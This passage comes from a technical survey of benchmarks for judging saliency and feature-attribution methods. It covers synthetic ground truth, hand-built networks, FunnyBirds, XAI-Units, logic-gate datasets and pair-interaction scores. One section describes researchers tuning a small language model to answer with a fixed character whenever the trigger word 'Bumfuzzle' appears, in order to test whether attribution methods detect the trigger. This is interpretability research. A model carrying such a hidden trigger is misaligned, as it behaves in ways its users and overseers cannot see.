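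Training on a larger and more varied set than these two images would rule out many shortcuts. But more images of the same design would not have forced the network to use both objects, because either one was enough to determine the class. The rule also doesn't determine which features of an object the network uses. A network may recognise a square by its whole shape, its straight lines or just its corners.

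### Equally accurate models with different attributions

The features a model uses can also depend on the kind of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models, which sort cases through a series of splits, and a logistic regression on each of 24 real datasets. The models' average accuracies ranged from 79.2% to 82.7%. All five models predicted the same class for about 68% of the test cases. On those cases, the study made 93,510 pairwise comparisons of the models' Shapley-value attributions.

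The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models but 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The share below 0.5 ranged from 12.3% on a banknote dataset with four features to 61.4% on a text dataset with 856 features. In a set of criminal-justice records, among defendants whom both models classified as high-risk, the main feature was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

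The size of the gap between kinds of model is less certain than its existence. The study used one Shapley program for the trees and another for the logistic regression, which may account for some of the gap. With LIME on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. In a control experiment with identical training data, two runs of the tree-based program XGBoost agreed perfectly, while XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so the two runs may have produced the same model.

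Neural networks were less consistent. Pairs of networks had an average correlation of 0.552, and 34.4% of the comparisons fell below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suspects that the training process led the networks to different solutions. A benchmark that trains only one network may therefore partly measure that network's peculiarities.

None of the 24 datasets has a known correct attribution, so the study can't show which attributions were faithful. It does show why one list of correct scores may not suit every model trained on the same data. Suppose the label is 1 whenever $x_0 x_1$ is positive, and the two features are independent and symmetric around zero. A neural network can learn this rule, but a logistic regression can't, because neither feature has a linear trend with the label. The regression gives both features weights near zero, so a faithful attribution for it must also be near zero,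 even though the features fully determine the label. A designer would notice this failure because the model would be right only about half the time. The mismatch is harder to notice with redundant features, because a model can ignore one of them and still be perfectly accurate.

### Checking what a trained model has learned

A designer can reduce this problem by testing the model before using it to judge saliency methods. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) check a network's accuracy on up to twelve groups of images with different combinations of objects before defining which objects a map should highlight or avoid. If adding a letter never changes the prediction but adding a box does, the network is probably using the box. The review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also describes datasets altered with watermarks, blurring or colour shifts so that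 a classifier can become highly accurate only by relying on the alteration.

These checks cover only the differences that the designer thought to test. They establish that an object matters, but not how much or which of its pixels the network uses. For example, a network might recognise the letter B from one vertical stroke. A map marking only that stroke would be faithful but would overlap poorly with a ground-truth region covering the whole letter.

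### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and Li's team avoided the uncertainty about what a network has learned by not training one. In their main test, an image contains patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network has to name the colour that covers the most pixels. They built it from units that recognise whole numbers. The unit

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

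outputs 1 if the whole number $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. To detect exactly 5, the network subtracts $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, identify a colour:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big).$$

Later layers count the pixels of each colour. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, so it is not trivially small.

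Each foreground pixel adds one to the count for its colour, so the ground truth gives all of these pixels weights of equal size. The weights are positive for pixels of the target colour and negative for pixels of the other foreground colours, because the network's last step converts the counts into probabilities, and a higher count for one colour lowers the probabilities of the others.

This design made it possible to trace particular failures. Integrated Gradients was much more precise with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as its baseline than with black, although the two colours look almost the same. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Grad-CAM missed the negative pixels entirely. LIME's results depended heavily on which program cut the image into patches.

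Zhang and colleagues also used the network to examine tests that need no ground truth. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how fast the output rises. Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar images, so the researchers added channels that react erratically to colours the network wasn't designed to handle. Adding these channels lowered the correlation between the insertion test's ranking of the methods and the ground-truth ranking from 0.42 to 0.02. For a test that removes random groups of pixels, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

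The main weakness is that a network with hand-set weights may not resemble a trained one. The colour detector stays at zero until the three channels together are within one brightness level of the target, on a scale that runs to 255. The detector is therefore flat along almost all of the straight line that Integrated Gradients follows from the background to a bright colour. A trained network is unlikely to respond so abruptly, so a method might do better or worse here than in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation on designed networks alone might be biased, and offer the setup as a check for failures.

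### Removing parts of an image

The last approach keeps a trained network and runs experiments to measure what it uses. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The software can redraw a scene without the beak, for instance, and the resulting drop in the network's score for the correct species is the beak's ground-truth importance.

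Removing part of an ordinary photograph leaves a grey patch or some other unnatural gap, and the gap itself may change the network's output. Here the new drawing shows whatever was behind the removed part. The researchers also removed random parts from half of the training images, so that the network would also be trained on incomplete birds. Since an incomplete bird may match several species, they trained the network to accept every species that fits the remaining parts.

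To score a method, they add up its pixel scores within each of the five parts, rank the parts by total, and compare that ranking with the one found by experiment. They rescale the rank correlation to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship. The table gives this score for four methods on three networks. One of the methods, RISE, covers the image with many random masks and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the output is high.

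| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

A different method comes first on each network, although the images and the definition of importance are the same. Some of these leads are too small to trust. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients' lead over RISE is about as large as the change in its score when the researchers retrained the network (0.022) or used a larger test set (0.032). The gap between the two methods on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is much larger, at 0.14. All four methods did poorly on ResNet-50, where the best score corresponds to a correlation of only 0.18.

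Hesse and colleagues point out that removing one part at a time assumes the network processes each part individually, which may not be true. For example, if the beak and the tail each identify a species on their own, both may get a ground-truth importance near zero even though the network uses them, as happens with OR.

### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to three kinds of data. They define the importance of component $S_j$ as

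$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input after an intervention on that component. What the intervention does depends on the data:

- **Binary images:** The researchers turned the birds into white silhouettes on black. Some species differed only in colour, so 47 of the 50 remained. The intervention turns a part black.
- **Time series:** They traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from a fixed centre, giving a sequence of up to 1,251 values. The intervention removes a part from the silhouette and then traces the outline again.
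- **Tabular data:** Each row has three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if $0.5\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1) + 0.25\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2) + 0.125\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ exceeds 0.6. The intervention lowers one feature by a single step.

Each type of data also had its own model: a ResNet-50 for the images, a linear classifier on features from random filters for the time series, and a small neural network for the table. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, were 0.89, 0.63 and 0.98. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that the weaker models do not invalidate the test, since the intervention measures what a model does whether or not its prediction is right. This is an advantage over ground truth from the data. In the time series, though, removing a wing can shorten the outline and shift all the values that follow, so the change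 in output may partly reflect the shift.

The study tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. The methods included two variants of T-SHAP, which adapts Shapley values to time series, and LORE, which learns simple rules from artificial cases near the input. The main measure was similarity, $\sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$, where $e_j$ is the method's score for component $j$. If the $e_j$ and the $g_j$ each sum to 1, a perfect match scores 1. The second measure was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which treats the two lists as probability distributions and is lower for a better match.

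| Method | Images: similarity | Images: KL | Time series: similarity | Time series: KL | Table: similarity | Table: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 1.903 | – | – | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 1.905 | – | – | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 1.895 | – | – | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 1.217 | 0.442 | 0.907 | 0.560 | 3.806 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 1.551 | 0.007 | 5.315 | 0.601 | 2.315 |
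| RISE | 0.343 | 1.915 | 0.522 | 0.790 | – | – |
| T-SHAP (regions) | – | – | 0.386 | 1.784 | – | – |
| T-SHAP (windows) | – | – | 0.424 | 1.055 | – | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 | 1.204 |

On images, the ranking depends on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity but the best KL divergence. It also did best on a third measure, which tests whether relevant pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. A random map would score 0.5 on this measure. LIME scored 0.932, KernelSHAP 0.848, and the other four methods between 0.500 and 0.573. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the higher scores of LIME and KernelSHAP to their patches, which separate the bird from the background. Both methods could therefore find the bird without dividing the importance correctly among its parts.

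The similarity scores also vary widely across images. Integrated Gradients has a mean of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 with that mean is about 0.49, so many images must have scored near 0 or 1. The mean is therefore a poor guide to a typical image's score, and the lead of 0.038 over KernelSHAP is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is better.

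On time series, RISE ranked first on all three measures, but the study did not run the gradient-based methods there. On the tabular data, the plain gradient was nearly perfect and far ahead of every other method, but this result follows largely from the definition of importance.

### How the definition picks the winner

Lowering a feature by one small step is almost the same as taking a derivative:

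$$f(x) - f(x - 0.01\,e_j) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j},$$

where $e_j$ here is a step of size 1 in feature $j$ alone. The factor of 0.01 is the same for every feature and disappears when the scores are rescaled. The plain gradient was therefore bound to do well, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP were measuring something else, namely each feature's contribution compared with zero.

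The two quantities can differ greatly even when the features do not interact. Take the weighted sum of sines, before the cut-off, at $x = (1, 0.5, 0.5)$. Setting each feature to zero in turn lowers the sum by 0.5, 0.177 and 0.088, so the features' shares of the total are 65%, 23% and 12%. Lowering each feature by 0.01 instead gives shares of about 1%, 66% and 33%, because the first sine curve is flat at $x_1 = 1$. An exact attribution based on setting features to zero would have a similarity of only 0.36 to one based on these small changes. Sampling error can't explain much of KernelSHAP's 0.601, because three features have only eight subsets and its 25 samples probably covered them all.

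For the images, the intervention removes an entire part, which favours a different method, occlusion, because the formula for $g_j$ is the same as the formula for occlusion. Occlusion that removes the same parts in the same way would get a perfect score whatever the network does. It was not among the nine methods, and adding it would have tested only whether the software worked.

Shapley values, by contrast, are marked wrong under this definition when features interact, except where the joint effects cancel out or rescaling hides the difference. Consider

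$$f = 2ab + 1.5c$$

at $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros. Removing $a$ or $b$ lowers the output by 2, and removing $c$ lowers it by 1.5, so the ground truth is (2, 2, 1.5). The Shapley values are (1, 1, 1.5), because $a$ and $b$ share their joint effect. They put $c$ first, while the ground truth puts it last. If the designer had defined importance as the average effect over all orders of adding features, the Shapley values would have been perfect and occlusion would have been wrong.

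A rule with known weights requires the same choice. Some older tabular benchmarks derive a single importance for each feature from the rule and apply it to every row, a practice Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise. A feature's weight can differ from its contribution at its current value, so a designer who treats the weights as the correct answer favours the plain gradient over methods that measure contributions.

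A benchmark's designer should therefore state which question its ground truth answers and compare only methods meant to answer that question. The designer could also report several ground truths for the same model. Each bird in FunnyBirds has five removable parts, so 32 drawings would cover every combination for one bird. The network's outputs on those drawings are enough to compute exact Shapley values and the effect of removing each part alone. The training images included birds with any number of parts missing, so these combinations would be familiar to the network.

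### What a set of tests can establish

A test can show that a method fails on a particular model, provided that the ground truth matches what the method is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues express this formally. They call a method $A$ faithful to level $\gamma$ across a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ if

$$M(A(f, D), f, D) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $M$ is the score and $D$ the data. One model with a score below $\gamma$ disproves the claim, but passing on a hundred models doesn't prove it if the class contains others.

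Tests can also expose faulty software or settings. On a linear model, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value must all return each feature's exact contribution compared with the baseline, so any other result means the program or its settings are wrong. KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.007 on time series is similarly suspicious because the two T-SHAP variants also estimate Shapley values and scored 0.386 and 0.424. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP scored poorly because it treated every time step as a separate feature, and perhaps because of the reference data they gave it. Both explanations concern how they applied the method, so the result is not evidence against Shapley values in general.

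A set of tests can show that the ranking of methods changes between scenarios. To attribute the change to the signal structure, the designer has to keep the network, the settings and the definition of importance fixed. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues see their results as support for the no free lunch theorem. The best method differed between their scenarios, but so did the models, the methods tested and the meaning of removal. The FunnyBirds comparison is cleaner because only the network changed, but it doesn't show whether signal structure affects the ranking.

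No set of synthetic scenarios can produce a universal ranking of saliency methods, because the overall average depends on how many scenarios of each kind the designer included. Nobody knows the right proportions for all the tasks people use these methods on. Hesse and colleagues doubt that a single score is enough to compare methods properly, and recommend using tests on natural images alongside their own.

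A good result also does not guarantee that a method will work on a structure the tests left out. With a baseline of zeros, input times gradient returns the exact contributions in every linear scenario, but its scores for XOR do not add up to the change in output. A designer could build any number of linear scenarios without discovering this.

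## Which methods cope with features that cancel or interact?

Saliency methods disagree most about joint effects, where one feature's influence depends on another. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a suite of tests to find out which methods handle these effects well. Each test isolates a single behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another, much like a unit test in software engineering. Most of the tabular tests also come with a ground-truth attribution.

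Lee and colleagues set the weights of the tabular networks by hand. For comparison, they also trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units on the same data. They ran seven methods from the Captum software library on 1,000 test cases per dataset and repeated the experiment five times. Each dataset has ten features, except the one for conflicts, which has ten additional cancelling features. They tested LIME with both an ordinary linear model and a lasso, which pulls coefficients towards zero. "Shapley sampling" is the estimate that averages over random orders of adding features.

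The table gives the mean squared error on the hand-built networks.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
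| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| LIME (lasso) | 0.005 | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Nearly every method is exact on weighted sums. Shapley sampling is best when features conflict, and Integrated Gradients has about three times the error of Shapley sampling there. Integrated Gradients is perfect when features interact, while Shapley sampling makes some errors.

### Why the ranking reverses

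In the conflict test, each ordinary feature $x$ has a partner $c$ that can cancel its effect. In Lee and colleagues' example, a patient's normal temperature would suggest a low risk of death, but the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. The partner differs from a suppressor variable, which cancels noise rather than the effect of a useful feature.

A network with one ReLU unit is enough to show what goes wrong. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, use

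$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x - c),$$

where $f$ is the risk of a heart attack, $x$ is chest pain, and $c$ is pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. With both features at 1, the unit receives −0.1 and outputs 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is input times gradient. For Integrated Gradients, the unit receives $-0.1\alpha$ at each point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from the baseline $(0, 0)$, so the gradient is zero there too. DeepLIFT's multiplier is also 0, because the unit outputs 0 for both the input and the baseline. All three methods give both features a score of zero, although the output would rise to 0.9 without $c$.

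The Shapley value does better because it also includes the case where $x$ is present without $c$. If $x$ is added first, it contributes 0.9 and $c$ then contributes −0.9. If $c$ is added first, neither feature changes anything. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.45 for $x$ and −0.45 for $c$.

The appendix to *XAI-Units* defines the correct scores. The ordinary feature gets the effect it would have with the canceller off, here 0.9, and the canceller gets the effect of switching it on, here −0.9. The Shapley values therefore have the right signs but are only half the correct size. Halving the gap should cut the squared error to a quarter, from 0.175 to 0.044. Shapley sampling scored 0.055, which is roughly consistent with this, and sampling error may account for the difference.

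In the interaction test, $c$ changes the weight of $x$. For example, a client's salary might count for more in a credit score if the client is old. Suppose the weight is 1 when $c = 0$ and 3 when $c = 1$. The library's documentation, XAI-Units' *model.interaction_features*, describes a network of linear layers and ReLU units for this test. For $x$ between 0 and 1, a simple network with this behaviour is

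$$f = 3x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100c).$$

With both features at 1, the ReLU unit is again inactive at the input and along the whole line from the baseline. Only $3x$ remains, so all three gradient-based methods give $x$ a score of 3 and $c$ a score of 0. The Shapley value gives $x$ a score of 2 and $c$ a score of 1, because it averages the 1 that $x$ adds when it comes first and the 3 that it adds when it comes second.

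This time the appendix assigns $x$ a credit of 3, its effect while the switch is on, and the switch a credit of 0, its effect while $x$ is zero. By this measure, the gradient-based methods are exactly right.

In both networks, $c$ acts by turning off a ReLU unit, and the gradient-based methods assign it no attribution for this effect. The conflict test counts that as an error, while the interaction test counts it as correct, because their ground truths remove the two features in opposite orders. The next table shows what would happen if the tests swapped rules, with $x$'s score listed before $c$'s in each cell.

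| | Conflict example | Interaction example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth in XAI-Units | 0.9, −0.9 | 3, 0 |
| Ground truth by the other test's rule | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Gradient-based methods | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.45, −0.45 | 2, 1 |

If the rules were swapped, the gradient-based methods would be perfect on the conflict and wrong on the interaction. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so it is halfway to the correct answer under either rule. The reversal mostly reflects which removal order each method matches, so it is poor evidence that some methods suit cancellation better and others suit interaction better.

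Both rules can be reasonable. A doctor may want to know that chest pain would have raised the risk, while a bank may want to know what salary contributes for this particular client. But a reader could wrongly take the zeros for the conflict to mean that the model ignores these features. Dejl and colleagues estimate that, on average, 49% of the neurons in ordinary fully connected networks take part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. Their method, CAFE, gives each feature separate positive and negative scores, and returns 0.9 and −0.9 in the example. Three of these researchers also worked on XAI-Units, whose ground truth for conflicts matches those scores.

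### Trained networks narrow the gap

On the trained networks, both differences almost disappear. For conflicts, Integrated Gradients' error falls from 0.175 to 0.060, slightly below Shapley sampling's 0.068. For interactions, it rises from 0.000 to 0.084, slightly above Shapley sampling's 0.074. Both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations across the five trials, which were about 0.02 for conflicts and 0.07 for interactions.

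Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network distributes a conflict over many units, so that fewer gradients are cut off. A smooth formula shows why this would bring Integrated Gradients closer to the Shapley value. The function $x(1 - c)$ also cancels $x$ when $c$ is 1, but gradually as $c$ rises from 0 to 1. At $(1, 1)$, both methods give ½ to $x$ and −½ to $c$. For the smooth interaction $x(1 + 2c)$, both give 2 and 1. The perfect score for Integrated Gradients on interactions therefore depends on an abrupt switch that training may not produce.

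The errors on trained networks also include the networks' own mistakes. The conflict networks had a mean squared prediction error of 0.160, so the ground truth doesn't describe them exactly.

### KernelSHAP and the number of samples

KernelSHAP estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley sampling, yet its error on conflicts is 0.470, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling. It also does much worse than the methods that give every cancelled pair zeros. The cause is probably too few samples. Captum's *KernelShap* documentation gives the default as 25 samples in the signature but 50 in the text below it, and Lee and colleagues don't report changing the default. The conflict test has 20 features, so a regression on 25 samples would have barely more data points than unknowns. The documented default in Alibi, another library, would be 2,088 samples for 20 features.

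The comparison is also uneven because the two methods count samples differently. A sample in KernelSHAP is one altered input, while Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* documentation describes a sample as a random order in which the program adds all the features one by one. With 20 features, 25 such orders take about 500 model evaluations.

A smaller run in XAI-Units' *Quickstart* guide supports this explanation. It uses three ordinary features and three cancellers, so KernelSHAP has only six scores to estimate. Its error is 0.045, close to Shapley sampling's 0.031 and well below DeepLIFT's 0.142. The 0.470 error is therefore weak evidence against KernelSHAP as a method, though it is a good reason not to trust the default setting.

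### A software fault and a questionable ground truth

The suite also exposed a fault in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. The test uses a classifier that turns its raw class scores (logits) into probabilities with softmax. Some features add the same amount to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so these features can't affect the prediction and should get scores of zero. On the hand-built networks, the mean squared attribution on these features was 0.000 for six methods and 62.9 for DeepLIFT.

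DeepLIFT's original paper recommends attributing the logits and then normalising the scores by subtracting each feature's average contribution over all classes. A feature that adds equally to every logit then scores zero. Captum applied this step when the user asked about probabilities and skipped it for logits, which is the wrong way round. Using the logits without normalisation reduced the error to 0.991, and adding normalisation reduced it to 0.000. On trained networks, the faulty version scored 0.002, among the best results, so a benchmark with only trained networks would probably have missed the fault.

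Another test concerns features whose zero value matters, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. Their ground truth, however, compares each feature with a baseline of zero, so the correct score for a feature at zero is zero. Five of the seven methods have no error on the hand-built version, but this does not show whether they detect a meaningful zero.

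Another test measures stability instead of accuracy, using the largest change in the attribution when the input changes slightly. The gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 100)$, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes 100, even though the output barely changes. Shapley sampling was the most stable on trained networks, at 1.0, compared with 17.9 for Integrated Gradients and 96.6 for input times gradient. It was also the most stable on the hand-built networks, but by a smaller margin.

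### Images and a trigger word

For images, Lee and colleagues placed shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds and measured how much of the attribution from DeepLIFT, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients fell on the object. When every object appeared equally often with every background, the share was 94% to 96% for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. When the background helped predict the object, the share fell to between 49% and 58% for both networks.

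The methods differed much less than the networks and datasets did. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer does worse on balanced images because it can use any part of the image from the start. The test cannot show whether the transformer used the background or the methods failed to explain its behavior.

For the text test, Lee and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer with a particular Chinese character whenever the prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". They tuned one version mildly and another more aggressively, and both responded to the word every time. The score is roughly the share of positive attribution that falls on the trigger word. Feature ablation is occlusion applied to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

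| Method | Prompts | Aggressively tuned | Mildly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley sampling | 100 | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.367 | 0.018 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1,000 | 0.040 | −0.006 |

Shapley sampling ran on fewer prompts because it took about ten times as long as the other methods. Feature ablation's perfect score makes sense if the trigger alone controls the answer, because removing any other word while the trigger is present would then change nothing. Shapley sampling also tests the other words without the trigger, when they may still affect how likely the model is to produce the character, which would explain its lower score. The problem with Integrated Gradients is that it follows a straight line between the numerical codes for two tokens, passing through points that correspond to no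 token.

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but none found the trigger reliably in the mild version. The successful results come from a model that tuning had damaged. Its accuracy on school maths problems was 8%, compared with about 50% for the mild version and the original. Knowing how a model responds to a word evidently isn't enough to know how its score depends on the rest of the prompt.

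### Fourteen methods on logical gates

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, test saliency methods on 21 datasets that combine AND, OR and XOR gates. Most of the datasets also include inputs that have no effect on the label. A method fails on a case if it scores an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. When several inputs are each sufficient, as in an OR gate with two true inputs, the method only has to credit one of them. This requirement is weaker than matching an exact score for each feature, and it doesn't depend on how a method divides a joint effect among features.

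The study tested 14 methods on small convolutional networks and transformers, and trained 404,880 networks, including those retrained to check the attributions. The main results use only networks that classified every case correctly. Even so, Integrated Gradients, the best method on this measure, ranked a needed input too low in about 25% of cases. KernelSHAP did so in 40% and Grad-CAM in 49%. No method consistently captured all the needed information in any scenario.

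Some of these failures would remain even if the scores were computed perfectly. In the earlier XOR example, for instance, the Shapley values are zero, so they can't be told apart from the scores of irrelevant inputs.

The study also ranks the methods on several other measures, such as how well the scores averaged over the whole dataset predict the class. The next table gives average ranks over all the measures, where 1 is best and 14 is worst. "Attention" relies on the weights a transformer uses to combine its inputs, LRP-Rollout combines such weights across layers, and feature permutation shuffles a feature's values between cases.

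| Gates in the data | Best method | Its average rank | Average rank of Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Integrated Gradients | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| OR | LRP-Rollout | 3.75 | 5.06 |
| XOR | Feature permutation | 3.50 | 4.75 |
| AND, OR | Integrated Gradients | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| AND, XOR | Attention | 3.81 | 7.00 |
| OR, XOR | Attention | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| AND, OR, XOR | Attention | 3.38 | 7.13 |

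The best method changes with the logical structure, but the ranks in the table aren't directly comparable, because Attention and LRP-Rollout run only on transformers, while Integrated Gradients ran on both kinds of network. Attention ranks high because of the other measures, even though it ranked a needed input too low in 35% of cases. For finding only which inputs matter, Integrated Gradients is still better on average. Schwenke and Atzmueller also treated negative scores in whichever way worked best for each method, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than they would in practice.

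They argue that real image and text tasks mostly resemble the mixture of AND and OR, since an object consists of several parts together (AND) and can appear in many places (OR). If so, Integrated Gradients would be a good choice, followed by KernelSHAP with an average rank of 3.94. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on real images or text.

### Scoring pairs of features

Instead of dividing a joint effect among single features, a method can give the pair a score of its own. With $v(S)$ again standing for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, the joint effect of $a$ and $b$ is

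$$v(\{a, b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

For XOR with both features at 1, each feature alone has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of −2. These effects add up to the output of 0, whereas single scores of 0 and 0 hide them. In both the conflict and interaction examples, $x$ alone has an effect, $c$ alone has none, and the pair has a joint effect. The three values are 0.9, 0 and −0.9 in the conflict, and 1, 0 and 2 in the interaction. The two ground truths in XAI-Units differ because one assigns the joint effect to $c$ and the other assigns it to $x$. Scoring the pair separately avoids having to assign the joint effect to either feature.

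Methods for scoring pairs don't all separate the effects this cleanly. Butler and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients twice, first to the model and then to the resulting scores. If $A_i$ stands for the operation that computes feature $i$'s score, the second-order scores are

$$a_{ij} = A_i A_j f, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} = A_i f.$$

They therefore add up to the ordinary scores. For AND, written $ab$, the result at $(1, 1)$ is ¼ for each of $aa$, $ab$, $ba$ and $bb$. Half of the joint effect is thus assigned to the single features, in $aa$ and $bb$, although neither feature has any effect alone. In a test with eight features and known products of two and three features, the method recovered the correct interactions from a model trained on 500 noisy observations.

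Oh (2026), in *Beyond feature attribution*, aims to separate main effects from interactions completely. Features are neutralised by replacing their values with random ones from the data. The main effect $M_i$ is the average drop in output when this happens to feature $i$ alone, and the interaction is

$$I_{ij} = D_{ij} - M_i - M_j,$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the average drop when it happens to both. Oh reports that on XOR this gives main effects below 0.01 and a dominant interaction, while SHAP spreads importance over the single features.

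The formulas do not give that result for an individual prediction. Take XOR at $(1, 1)$, where the output is 0, and suppose that 0 and 1 are equally common. Replacing either feature or both with random values raises the average output to ½, so each main effect is −½ and the interaction is $-½ + ½ + ½ = ½$. The main effects are as large in magnitude as the interaction. Averaging over all four inputs would cancel both the main effects and the interactions. Oh's main effect is occlusion with random replacement values, so it includes a feature's joint effects.

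Pair scores are also harder to read because there are so many of them. Twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs. Pairs aren't always enough, either. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that a simple explanation of an XOR with $n$ inputs needs scores for groups of up to $n$ features. Collapsing pair scores into one number per feature shortens the list but brings back the problem with single-feature scores. When Schwenke and Atzmueller did this with SHAP-IQ, a method that estimates Shapley-style interactions, it ranked a needed input too low in 45% of cases, slightly more often than KernelSHAP.

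Butler and colleagues draw the scores as a graph, with features as points and joint effects as lines of varying thickness. Their example, a model of house prices in Taipei, has six features and so 15 possible lines. The graph shows that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude act together. With 20 features, a graph could have 190 lines and would be much harder to follow. It is also unknown whether people understand a model better when they can see its conflicts, and Dejl and colleagues call for user studies on this.

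A user who already suspects a particular pair of features can avoid most of this computation by running the model four times: with both features present, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. These runs give the two single effects and the joint effect exactly for the chosen baseline.

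## Which methods cope with image evidence that is spread out or misleading?

The evidence for an image's label may lie in several places at once, and most of the pixels belong to a background that the model may or may not use. SMERF, a 2022 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, was an early demonstration that this causes problems for saliency methods. It keeps the same few objects and changes the rule that links them to the label. Most methods do noticeably worse when the rule involves more than one object.

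### One object or several

SMERF images are 64 pixels square and show white objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). Any of the three may be missing, which gives twelve kinds of image. The label follows one of seven rules. Two depend on a single object and one depends on both boxes. In the other four, the presence of one box determines which other object matters.

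When the label depends on both boxes, it is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Kim's team trained a convolutional network on 36,000 such images. Its accuracy was at least 96.8% on each of the twelve kinds of image, so it was almost certainly using the boxes and not the letter. On an image with both boxes, a correct saliency map should mark the boxes' 116 pixels and avoid the letter.

To measure overlap, the benchmark selects the map's highest-scoring pixels, taking as many as the relevant objects contain. About two thirds of these pixels must fall on those objects for an overlap of 0.5, which Kim and colleagues consider a lenient threshold. They also measure the share of all attribution that falls on the relevant objects, because overlap can miss errors. For example, if a map gives every pixel of the right object a score of 1 and every pixel of a wrong object 0.8, the overlap can be perfect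 even though the wrong object gets much of the attribution.

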